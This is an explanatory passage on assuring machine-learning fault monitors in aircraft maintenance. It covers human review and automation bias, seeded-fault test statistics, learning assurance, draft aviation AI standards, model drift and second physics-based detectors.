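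The 2025 document also describes degrees of autonomy. Software is "conditionally autonomous" if it acts alone in some cases and calls for a person in others, for example by filtering out normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. Most fault monitors work this way, because a specialist reviews the alerts but nobody reviews the aircraft without alerts. IMDRF notes the same weakness in its example of a program that looks for early signs of diabetes in health records. Patients may come to harm much later if the program never presents their cases for review. A fault monitor may therefore be effectively autonomous when it misses a fault, even if a person reviews its false alerts.

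The FDA also considers how much time the user has. US law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules, and the FDA explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA believes that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. Covington adds that the FDA's overall approach to such software has not changed, and that it is still unclear which decisions count as time-critical.

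### How ReMAP applies the rule to maintenance

Bieber and colleagues found maintenance equivalents for all three uses. A monitor *informs* when a reliability engineer uses it to collect statistics on the whole fleet. It *drives* maintenance when it helps a specialist diagnose faults and choose tasks. At the third level, *executing*, mechanics use the monitor while working on the aircraft.

For a monitor that only informs, Bieber and colleagues think only the spurious condition is relevant. A hazard that would otherwise be major then falls to MINOR--. The result resembles that of the medical rule, which subtracts levels, but they reached it by dropping the late, lost and erroneous conditions. MINOR-- is three levels below major on ReMAP's extended scale, while two levels below major on the standard aviation scale is "no safety effect".

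Dropping the lost condition is questionable because fleet statistics also influence maintenance. In ReMAP's model, the reliability engineer reports to the engineering team, which proposes changes to the maintenance programme. If the monitor misses half of all worn pumps, the pumps will look more reliable than they are, and the team may propose inspecting them less often. People would have several chances to notice the mistake, but failures could still stay hidden for longer. MINOR-- is safe only if the airline does not use the monitor's statistics to justify a longer inspection interval.

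Bieber and colleagues did not set a reduction for monitors that drive maintenance. They said they would need to know how the airline combined the monitor with its time-based tasks. The airline might keep every existing task or use the monitor to adjust inspection intervals.

The inspection figures support their caution. With a P-F interval of 200 hours, an airline that keeps inspecting every 150 hours can expect its mechanics to find about 93% of the degradations that the monitor misses. If it extends the inspection interval to 600 hours, they will find at most 30%. The specialist may use the monitor the same way in both cases, and both count as "driving" maintenance. A one-level reduction would be too small for the first case or too large for the second.

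### Experiments on over-reliance

Crediting human review as a safety barrier assumes that reviewers notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption in medicine by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice on cases with known answers.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. In 12 of the 40 cases, they saw a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion for the standard breast-imaging score. When the suggestion was incorrect, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

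People may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. A maintenance specialist who reads a colleague's mistaken diagnosis before forming an opinion could therefore be misled too.

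The paper reports a result similar to missed alerts, in which incorrect prompts from tumour-detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found without it. It also cites a population-scale study in which accuracy was 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested letting the AI abstain from some predictions as a possible remedy. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% with the AI's prediction and 62% when the AI could abstain. The diagnoses were yes-or-no, so 53% is close to guessing. Abstention recovered nearly all the lost accuracy but increased false negatives, or missed diagnoses. False negatives are the more dangerous kind of error for a fault monitor, so an airline that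 wants its monitor to report "unsure" should test whether staff take this to mean "probably fine".

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate overall. A correct diagnosis became incorrect after the pathologists used the AI in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

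These percentages are not comparable with the mammogram results, because the lung trial counted harm across all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, while the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong suggestions. If an AI were wrong in 1% of cases and people followed a fifth of its wrong suggestions, the harm would be only 0.2% of all cases. The lung trial is therefore good evidence that the assistance was worth having, but weak evidence that pathologists can act as a barrier against the AI's errors.

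An experiment's setting also seems to affect whether it finds automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to them, and in the studies that did find bias among experts on realistic tasks, the effect was much weaker. The survey suggests that participants often lacked an incentive to check the recommendations properly.

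That explanation gives some hope for maintenance, where specialists know the aircraft and have good reason to care. But it doesn't fit the mammogram study, in which trained radiologists read a familiar kind of image. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, also cites research suggesting that an AI's mistakes can affect even medically trained users who understand AI.

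The size of the effect in a maintenance control centre is hard to estimate. Experiments usually contain many wrong recommendations because researchers need enough of them to measure over-reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 study of decisions in medical emergencies, gives this reason for showing each participant three incorrect recommendations alongside nine correct ones. The researchers did not include more errors because participants might have stopped trusting the system. A real monitor may be wrong much less often, and people who seldom see it fail have less reason to check it.

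### Whether time and explanations help

IMDRF and Bieber et al. both assume that people catch errors better when they have more time. The evidence from pathology is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure had no significant effect on how often it occurred, but the errors were worse when time was short. The researchers warn that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect on frequency.

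*What's the Difference?* describes another pathology experiment, in which the AI's advice sometimes matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate of the share of tumour cells. The match reinforced the mistake, which the researchers call "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened this effect. A common proposal is to make specialists record their own judgement before they see the model's output. This may protect them against copying a wrong suggestion, but not against one that agrees with a mistake they have already made.

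Maintenance staff need time to review an alert, but time alone may not be enough. In the Boeing 787 incident, the airline had ten days to reconsider a correct alert and left the deadline unchanged.

Explanations have also had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

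An explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing if the reader cannot check it independently. A picture that highlights the data behind a prediction may look plausible whether or not the prediction is right. An explanation such as "pump pressure has fallen by 8% since Monday" is more useful because a specialist can check it against another gauge. Even this kind of explanation does not help when the monitor misses a worn pump, because the specialist receives no alert to review.

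### Distrust of alerts

People can also trust a monitor too little. IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider "notification fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to frequent alerts. Earlier false alerts contributed to the delay in the 787 incident, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often staff ignore correct alerts.

Ignoring alerts can be a bad decision even when most of them are false. Suppose each check costs $1,000 and each undetected fault costs the airline $100,000 on average. If 4% of alerts are genuine, checking 100 alerts costs $100,000 and avoids $400,000 in losses, so the airline should check them all. But a planner who pulls an aircraft from service sees the cost of the delay immediately, and in 96 cases out of 100 the mechanics find nothing. After a few months, the planner may well start putting the checks off.

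Over-reliance and distrust can exist in the same team, and both make people less likely to act. Staff who have seen many false alerts may delay responding to the next one. The same staff may have rarely seen the monitor miss a fault, so they inspect a part less carefully when there is no alert. Reducing false alerts would reduce the delays but could increase over-reliance, because the monitor would seem more reliable.

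### How much credit a human response deserves

In layer of protection analysis, engineers at process plants estimate how often a dangerous event would start and multiply this by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. They commonly assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, so they credit the response with reducing the risk by a factor of 10. To claim this credit, they need an alarm that is clear and independent of whatever caused the event, a defined response, and enough time to carry it out.

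The same measure works for the other human barriers. If people catch a share *c* of the monitor's errors, they reduce the number that get through by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*).

| Human barrier | Errors caught | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection every 150 hours, 90% detection | 93% | 14 |
| Operator's response to an alarm, by convention | 90% | 10 |
| Very experienced radiologists, wrong AI suggestion | 45.5% | 1.8 |
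| Inspection every 600 hours, 90% detection | 30% | 1.4 |
| Inspection every 600 hours, 60% detection | 20% | 1.25 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong AI suggestion | 19.8% | 1.2 |

The comparison is rough because the rows describe different tasks and a wrong mammogram rating is not always a missed cancer. But a factor of 10 looks too high for a specialist reviewing a model's output. The conventional figure applies to an operator responding to a correct alarm about the plant, whereas the reviewer has to work out that the alarm is wrong. The reviewer also often relies on the same sensor data as the model, which violates the condition of independence. When the model misses a fault, there is no alarm to respond to, so an analyst should give the review no credit.

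### Human oversight in law and its critics

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

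These duties do not apply directly to every fault monitor. The Act treats safety components of some critical infrastructure, such as electricity and gas supply, as high-risk. For AI in products covered by EU aviation or railway law, it mostly leaves the requirements to sector rules, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when writing them. Ringstad and colleagues also argue that the Act's idea of risk concerns threats to human and societal values and fits poorly with major accidents.

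Ringstad and colleagues object mainly to treating people as the ultimate barrier. In Equinor's method, human work can be part of a barrier, but only as a defined safety-critical task for a particular installation, such as detecting a leak or starting a shutdown. Such a task also depends on the organisation around it. They warn that if AI takes over the core of a job, the people left to supervise it may be "out of the loop" and less able to intervene, and may lose the skills they would need.

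The loss of skills is a particular problem for the fallback barrier. If an airline stops inspecting a part for several years and the monitor then fails, its mechanics' detection rate for wear may have fallen below 90%, even though the back-up procedure still exists on paper.

There is still a good case for keeping people involved. A mechanic who examines the pump has evidence that the model lacks, and may recognise a kind of damage missing from the training data. People can also question an instruction that makes no sense for a particular aircraft. They do not need to be more accurate than the model on average, because a barrier is useful if it catches some of the model's errors.

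Trials that compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone measure how much the AI helps the doctor, so they do not settle the dispute. Judging the doctor as a barrier also requires comparing the pair with the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that made this comparison. Doctors with AI performed better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but not clearly better than the AI alone. This result supports Ringstad and colleagues' scepticism about expert review, but it has little bearing on inspections, in which a person collects new evidence.

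The objection is therefore stronger against a specialist who sees only the model's input data than against a mechanic who looks at the part. The airline still needs to measure the mechanic's detection rate, using parts whose true condition it knows. With 20 worn parts, a mechanic with a 90% detection rate would find about 18 and one with a 60% rate would find about 12, so a small trial could often distinguish them. Measuring the rate through routine inspections would take much longer, because mechanics seldom find a defect and a missed one usually leaves no record until the part fails.

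## Assurance barriers such as testing and monitored introduction

Developers can test a fault monitor the way an airline can test a mechanic, by measuring its detection rate on parts whose true condition is known. Assurance barriers include such tests, checks on the training data, and a trial period in which the monitor runs alongside the existing inspections. Most of this work happens before the airline relies on the monitor. It can make missed alerts rarer, but it cannot correct one that occurs.

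### Performance, integrity and contingency

Bieber and colleagues drew three groups of technical hazards from the guidance on health monitoring, which has one assurance activity for each group. Performance assurance establishes that the monitor detects faults well enough, integrity assurance that its developers built it correctly, and contingency assurance that staff can notice and cover an outage.

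A monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a model recognises pump wear almost perfectly, but the ground software swaps the data from the main and backup pumps. The model would pass every performance test, and mechanics would still replace the wrong pump.

All three activities start from the monitor's intended use, because without it nobody can say how good is good enough.

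Contingency is probably the easiest of the three to test, because an airline can deliberately cut the data feed and time how long its staff take to notice. A test with a badly closed data card might also have revealed the misleading summary screens that the AAIB described after the 2009 Super Puma accident. Under the guidance, operators should also train their staff for outages and cover outages in the minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of action when an aircraft departs.

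### Direct and indirect evidence

To assure performance, developers have to show that the miss rate, false-alarm rate and warning time are adequate, and that one flight yields enough data for a reliable diagnosis. They also need to understand the failure, including how it begins, how fast it progresses and when somebody must intervene.

Direct evidence comes from the equipment itself or from something very similar. Bieber and colleagues list three sources:

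- service experience on similar aircraft that carry the monitor, including what mechanics found when they removed and inspected parts
- seeded tests, in which engineers introduce a defect, let it develop and check that the monitor responds
- trials on an aircraft that investigate cause and effect

Indirect evidence includes calculations of how damage grows and good results in other applications. It is usually cheaper than direct evidence but depends on an analogy. If a developer argues that a pump monitor will work on a new aircraft type because it worked on an older one, someone has to show that the two pumps wear in similar ways. Bieber and colleagues expect this to require some direct evidence, such as a few seeded tests on the new pump. They also suggest that ReMAP's simulations of the maintenance process could count as indirect evidence, but a simulated pump wears only in the ways its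 programmers included.

### How many seeded faults are enough

Suppose engineers seed faults in 30 separate pumps and the monitor detects all 30. A monitor that misses 10% of faults would still have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of detecting them all.

In general, a monitor with miss rate *m* detects all of *n* independent faults with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, engineers rule out any miss rate that would have given a perfect result less than 5% of the time. The highest miss rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

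(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 30 faults, *m* is 9.5%. The test supports a claim that the monitor misses fewer than about one fault in ten, and nothing stronger. Solving for *n* instead gives the number of faults needed to support a chosen miss rate:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*), or roughly 3/*m* when *m* is small.

| Miss rate to support | Seeded faults needed, with no misses |
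|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss in 30 faults raises the upper limit on the monitor's miss rate from 9.5% to about 15%. To support a miss rate below 1% with one miss, engineers would need to test 473 faults, compared with 299 if there were no misses.

These are numbers of faults, not sensor readings. A thousand readings from one worn pump show only how the monitor handles that pump. The Alstom track-circuit study had thousands of test samples but only ten fault cases. Even if the researchers had kept all ten for testing and detected every one, the result would have supported only the claim that the miss rate was below 26%.

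The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate because healthy flights are plentiful. If the monitor raises no alarm on 2,995 independent healthy flights, its developers can claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A medium-sized airline flies that many in a few weeks, although repeated flights by the same aircraft are not fully independent. Developers can therefore have a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate but only a rough one of the miss rate, which usually matters more for safety.

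### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

The formula assumes that the test faults are a random sample of the faults that will occur in service. Seeded faults are not, because engineers seed the faults they know about and can make. They may cut a neat notch in a gear, whereas a real crack might start below the surface at a point nobody expected.

The effect can be larger than the statistical uncertainty. Suppose 80% of real pump faults resemble the seeded ones and the other 20% are a kind of corrosion that nobody seeded. Thirty detections out of 30 limit the miss rate to 9.5% for the first group but give no limit at all for the second. In the worst case, the overall miss rate is

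0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 27.6%.

More seeded tests of the same kind would barely help, because even after a million of them the monitor might still miss every corroded pump, and so 20% of all faults. Spreading the same 30 tests over more kinds of fault leaves fewer tests for each kind. If the engineers seed six faults of each of five kinds and the monitor catches them all, the result supports only the claim that the monitor misses fewer than 39% of the faults of any one kind.

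There is good reason to worry about kinds of fault missing from the tests. In the 2009 Super Puma accident, the vibration data showed no unusual trend for the part of the gearbox that broke up. Successful tests on other gears and bearings would have given false confidence in that part.

To keep seeded tests realistic, developers should, under the guidance, match test conditions to the phase of flight in which the monitor normally gathers its data, such as cruise, and establish that results from a ground rig also hold in the air. Letting the defect grow also allows engineers to see how early the monitor responds. But they may have to run the part under a heavier load to make it fail within a reasonable time, and a fault that grows faster on the rig than in service will give a misleading warning time.

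A sensible check would be to take worn parts that mechanics have removed from aircraft, run them on the rig and compare their signals with those from seeded parts. If the signals differ clearly, the seeded results deserve little weight. A close match is reassuring only for the kinds of wear that mechanics have already found.

### Controlled introduction to service

Developers often cannot finish performance assurance before the monitor enters service. The guidance therefore allows a controlled introduction, in which the airline runs the monitor alongside its standard procedures and compares the results. Mechanics still inspect the pump every 100 hours, so a missed alert does little harm, and each inspection also tests the monitor on a real part.

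Worn parts turn up slowly. Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, and the pump begins to degrade once per 100,000 flight hours. The airline would see about three worn pumps a year, so it would need ten years to collect 30 and about a century to collect 299. A manufacturer that pooled data from 1,000 aircraft could collect 299 in about ten years, so sharing records between airlines would help far more than extending one airline's trial by a few months.

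Airlines often cannot inspect how a supplier built the off-the-shelf software they use on the ground, so Bieber and colleagues call for a satisfactory service history and an independent check of the software's results. One such check compares the actions the monitor proposes with the maintenance that inspections showed to be necessary. The airline may stop checking once the two have agreed consistently over a significant quantity of data.

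Stopping once the monitor has "consistently agreed" with the mechanics is a poor rule when faults are rare. If 10,000 inspections find three worn pumps, a monitor that never raises an alert agrees with the mechanics 99.97% of the time. The airline should count agreements on worn pumps separately and continue the comparison until it has enough of them.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the inspections. If the monitor and the mechanic both miss a small crack, the record shows agreement. The monitor's result may sway mechanics, so during the trial they should preferably inspect the part before seeing the result.

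### Why ordinary software assurance fits trained models badly

Integrity assurance is well established for conventional aircraft software. Engineers write down what the software must do, design it to meet those requirements and trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. The cabin-pressure alert in the 2017 Boeing 787 incident followed a fixed rule about valve positions. A reviewer could find that rule in the requirements and check that the matching lines of code implemented it.

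This method fails for a trained model. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two industry standards bodies, gives the main reasons. People cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, and they cannot trace its details to the functions it is meant to perform. In a neural network with 100,000 numerical weights, for example, no single weight detects worn bearings, so the reviewer has nothing to match with the requirement.

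Conventional assurance also avoids assigning failure probabilities to software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers assign probability targets to hardware, which wears out and breaks. For software, they assign a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must look for and correct mistakes. Software whose failure would have worse effects gets a higher level.

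A trained model needs some of both. It is software, so the same input always gives the same output unless the model keeps learning. But its developers expect it to be wrong on some inputs, and they cannot remove those errors individually, as they would bugs. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These views are consistent only if the requirement includes an error rate. A model that misses 5% of worn pumps is then "correct" if its requirement allows 5%, so it matters a great deal how that figure was chosen.

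### Learning assurance step by step

Learning assurance extends the conventional process to cover training. Bieber and colleagues list seven steps:

1. **Data management.** Engineers choose the training, validation and test data and check that the records are correct and complete for the intended use. They also keep the datasets independent. If readings from one pump appear in both the training and test data, the model may score well by recognising that pump.
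2. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the settings and the measures of success, and justify the measures. For a pump monitor, they would choose the miss rate on worn pumps over plain accuracy.
3. **Model training.** They train the model and use the validation data to measure its performance, its bias (systematic error) and its variance (how much it would change with a different sample of training data).
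4. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the trained model on the test data.
5. **Model implementation.** They convert the model into a program for the computer that will run it, and record any simplifications.
6. **Inference model verification.** They check that the converted program behaves like the trained model. If the conversion rounds some numbers, a worn pump's score might drop from 0.81 to 0.79 and fall below an alert threshold of 0.80.
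7. **Data verification.** Somebody independent checks that the team managed the datasets properly.

EASA puts two more steps at the start in its own guidance, one for planning and one for requirements and architecture.

The first step is especially important. In the earlier example of a model trained and tested only on European flights, only the data checks in steps 1 and 7 can reveal the problem, and only if the person doing them knows that the airline also flies to other climates.

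The process also cannot make up for missing evidence. If a team has records of only eight worn pumps, then however carefully it divides them between training and testing, it will have too few to train a model well or to measure its miss rate.

Researchers are still working out how to carry out some of the steps. EASA managed a two-year project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives. The project studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model is robust and generalises to new data (EASA, 2026). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from a three-year US project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

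### Rules and standards still in draft

Developers have no finished aviation standard for this work yet. EASA published its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but doesn't mention a second proposal or a final rule.

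In June 2026, EASA also published a draft third issue of its non-binding concept paper on AI, and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that run with the human user remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Neither addition matters much for a typical fault monitor. A monitor that sends alerts to a specialist who decides what to do fits EASA's Level 1, in which AI supports human analysis and decisions. If it booked the repair automatically under human oversight, it would be closer to Level 2.

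A principle in the September paper is more useful for ground-based monitors. EASA says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Having a specialist review every alert does not meet the condition, because nobody checks whether the monitor is right when it raises no alert. The airline has a fair argument for exemption while mechanics keep inspecting the pump at the original interval, but it loses that argument once it relies on the monitor to justify a longer interval.

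The main industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027.

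The August 2025 draft covered only airborne and air traffic systems, and only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Developers could not use it above development assurance level C, which normally corresponds to a major effect. A monitor running on an airline's own ground computers would fall outside its scope, though its developers could still follow the process voluntarily. The autoencoder in the helicopter-engine study would not fit well either, since it learned from healthy records without labelled faults. Engineers turn to such models because labelled faults are scarce, which makes this gap awkward.

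For industrial plant, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, on functional safety and AI. An early scope statement covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for designing safety functions. The comment period for the third part, which contains examples, ended in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes the whole specification as still under development in October.

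The hydrogen paper also explains how developers classify an AI system under the existing ISO and IEC guidelines. They assign one of six usage levels, from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, where it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The paper classifies its own system as level D because it helps operators picture where leaking hydrogen might spread, while a separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic protects the plant. A fault monitor could be classified as level D on the same grounds if separate inspections or protection systems were responsible for safety, but not if it had replaced the only inspection of a backup pump.

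### Drift and retraining

A monitor can get worse after release even if nobody changes it. Pai's definition of a model's failure probability explains why. Add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model is wrong:

*P*(failure) = sum of *P*(*x*) over every input *x* that the model gets wrong.

A monitor's miss rate depends on which inputs the model misses and how often those inputs occur in operation. Suppose a monitor detects every worn pump except those with corrosion. If 2% of worn pumps have corrosion, the miss rate is 2%. If the airline starts flying to humid coastal airports and that share rises to 20%, the miss rate also rises to 20%, ten times the figure in the old test report, even though the software hasn't changed.

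EASA advises authorities to ask how an organisation will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. Changed inputs show up in the sensor data, but a rising miss rate is much harder to detect. With three worn pumps a year, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% means an average of 0.6 misses a year instead of 0.3. An airline could not tell the difference for many years. It also loses its best source of data on misses when it ends the controlled introduction and drops the old inspection. Keeping the inspection on a tenth of the fleet would preserve some evidence, but it would find a worn pump only about once every three years.

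Retraining a monitor on recent records can reinforce its mistakes. If the monitor misses a worn pump and nobody inspects it, the pump is recorded as healthy, and the next version learns from that false label to miss similar pumps. Engineers can reduce this risk by training only on pumps whose condition somebody has confirmed, but this leaves them with fewer records.

A retrained model needs its own tests, because it may be better on average and still miss faults that the old version caught. Suppose the old version detected 28 of 30 seeded faults and the new one detects 29. If the new version's single miss is a severe crack that the old version found, an airline using it may be worse off. The team should compare the versions fault by fault. It should also add some new test faults each time it retrains the model, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it detects the same 30 faults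 are in effect training it on them.

The draft of ED-324 avoids part of this difficulty by excluding models that continue to learn in service. Developers can still retrain a model offline and assess the result as a new version. A model that updates itself every day would offer little benefit for a pump that wears over hundreds of flight hours.

### ReMAP's matrix of required assurance

Bieber and colleagues propose how much assurance a monitor needs at each severity level:

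| Severity of the monitoring failure | Performance | Contingency | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | None |
| MINOR-- | Basic | None | None |
| MINOR- | Basic | Basic | None |
| Minor | Reinforced | Reinforced | Basic |
| Major | Reinforced | Reinforced | Reinforced |

At the two added levels, MINOR-- and MINOR-, indirect evidence of performance is enough. At the minor and major levels, developers need some direct evidence or a controlled introduction. The contingency column refers to the fallback preparations described among the human barriers. Bieber and colleagues say only that integrity work should go further for a major effect than for a minor one.

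For the backup pump, the assurance needed depends on the monitor's intended use. If the monitor replaces the pump's inspection, a missed alert is major and the bottom row applies. If the airline uses the same monitor only for fleet statistics, Bieber and colleagues would grade a missed alert MINOR--, and a calculation or a comparison with another application would be enough.

The matrix is preliminary, and its main weakness is that Bieber and colleagues did not measure how much any assurance activity lowers the likelihood of a hazard. They assumed that reinforced work lowers it more than basic work, and planned to add quantitative limits later in the project. An analyst therefore cannot turn "reinforced" into a reduction factor like those for human barriers.

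"Some direct evidence" is too vague for the same reason. One successful seeded test would arguably count, but by the formula above, it rules out only miss rates above 95%.

The lack of any integrity requirement at MINOR-- and MINOR- is also debatable. Bieber and colleagues require performance assurance at MINOR-- to limit false alarms. But software that assigns readings to the wrong aircraft will also raise false alarms, and tests of the model alone will not reveal the mistake. A basic check that data reach the right record would take little effort, even at the lowest levels.

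### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor KBR, starts from the safety target and works down to the model. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Losing the alert without the crew's knowledge is a minor failure, because pilots are expected to watch for the signs themselves. The limit for this failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

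An earlier safety assessment of the system used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to set the share of that limit for missed signs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one in 5,000.

The system collects results from 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive, so Pai's method has to find both the number of positives to require and the error rate to allow per image. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system needs six positives out of 12 and the network misses the sign in 12% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses, which would leave the sign unconfirmed, is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. This meets the target despite the network's mediocre performance on single images.

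However, this result depends mostly on the assumption that errors in the 12 images are independent. If low sun hides one sign in 1,000 from the camera throughout the approach, the network misses that sign in all 12 images, and this alone makes the system fail five times as often as the target allows. Fault monitors that wait for several exceedances before alerting have the same weakness, because a poorly placed sensor can miss the wear on every flight.

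The same top-down reasoning gives a target for the pump monitor. Suppose the pump begins to degrade once per 10,000 flight hours, the monitor misses a fraction *m* of these cases, and every missed case ends in failure. The rate of missed failures is then 10⁻⁴ × *m* per flight hour, which must stay within the FAA's limit for the severity of the failure.

| Severity of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Highest miss rate | Seeded faults needed, with no misses |
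|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 29 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A developer can realistically seed 29 faults for a major failure, provided they resemble real ones, but not 300,000. The figures for a major failure also somewhat understate the testing needed, because the limit covers every cause of the failure. If missed alerts may account for only a tenth of that limit, the highest allowable miss rate falls to 1% and the developer needs 299 faults. The calculation allows a higher miss rate for parts that rarely degrade, since the monitor has fewer chances to miss a fault, but those parts also have the fewest records for training.

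### The case against relying on tests alone

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make a broader objection in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They hold that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. On this view, a long run of successful tests cannot replace knowing why the component works, because without that knowledge nobody can argue that the tests covered every condition in which it might fail.

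For example, an engineer who understands a simple pressure rule can work out whether corrosion in a pump would trigger it, even if nobody has tested a corroded pump. If the detector is a neural network, the engineer has to find a corroded pump and test the network on it.

One defence of testing is that engineers know a good deal about the physics of wear, and the guidance requires them to show it. If they can show that every important kind of wear lowers the pump's pressure, and that the model responds reliably to lower pressure, they have a reason to expect the model to work on kinds of wear they did not seed. This argument is reasonable for a small model with a few meaningful inputs and a failure that is at most major. It is much less convincing for a large network that takes in raw vibration data, because the engineers may not know which features it uses.

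Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should trust the learned component as little as possible. They recommend guarding it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered, whose behaviour people can understand well enough to assure.

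## Technical barriers such as second algorithms and runtime checks

The simpler systems that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend would count as technical barriers in ReMAP's scheme, because they are engineered elements that operate while the fault monitor is in use. For example, a second algorithm may find a worn pump that the model misses, or a runtime check may show that nobody should rely on the model's result for a particular flight.

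Bieber and colleagues devote a section each to human and assurance barriers but give only one example of a technical barrier, T1. The health-monitoring guidance they reviewed does not discuss technical barriers, which they attribute to the authorities' preference for setting objectives. That preference is sensible, because a rule requiring a second algorithm would apply even where a better sensor would do more for safety. But as a result, ReMAP's matrix of required assurance has no column for technical barriers, so a developer who adds one gets no credit for it and no advice on how good it has to be.

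Aircraft designers have suitable designs to draw on. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) takes several from the 1996 edition of the industry's guideline on aircraft development, including dissimilar designs that perform the same function, a monitor for a complex function, and a backup that can take over from it.

### A second detector in parallel

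In the T1 example, a second detector based on physics could work as follows:

1. Both detectors receive the readings from the same flight.
2. The learned model produces a score of 0.7, below its threshold of 0.8, and raises no alert.
3. The second detector uses the pump's speed and the fluid temperature to calculate the pressure that a healthy pump would deliver.
4. It compares this figure with the measured pressure and raises an alert if the gap is too large.
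5. The software shows both results to the technical specialist.

A physics-based detector is preferable as the second algorithm because its formula does not come from records of past failures. It can still detect a kind of wear that is missing from the training data, provided the wear lowers the pressure. A second neural network trained on the same few worn pumps would probably have many of the same gaps. ReMAP planned to combine machine learning with physics-based algorithms.

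The formula cannot detect wear that leaves the pressure unchanged. A separate pressure sensor would keep one faulty sensor from causing errors in both detectors, but it would add cost and another part that can fail.

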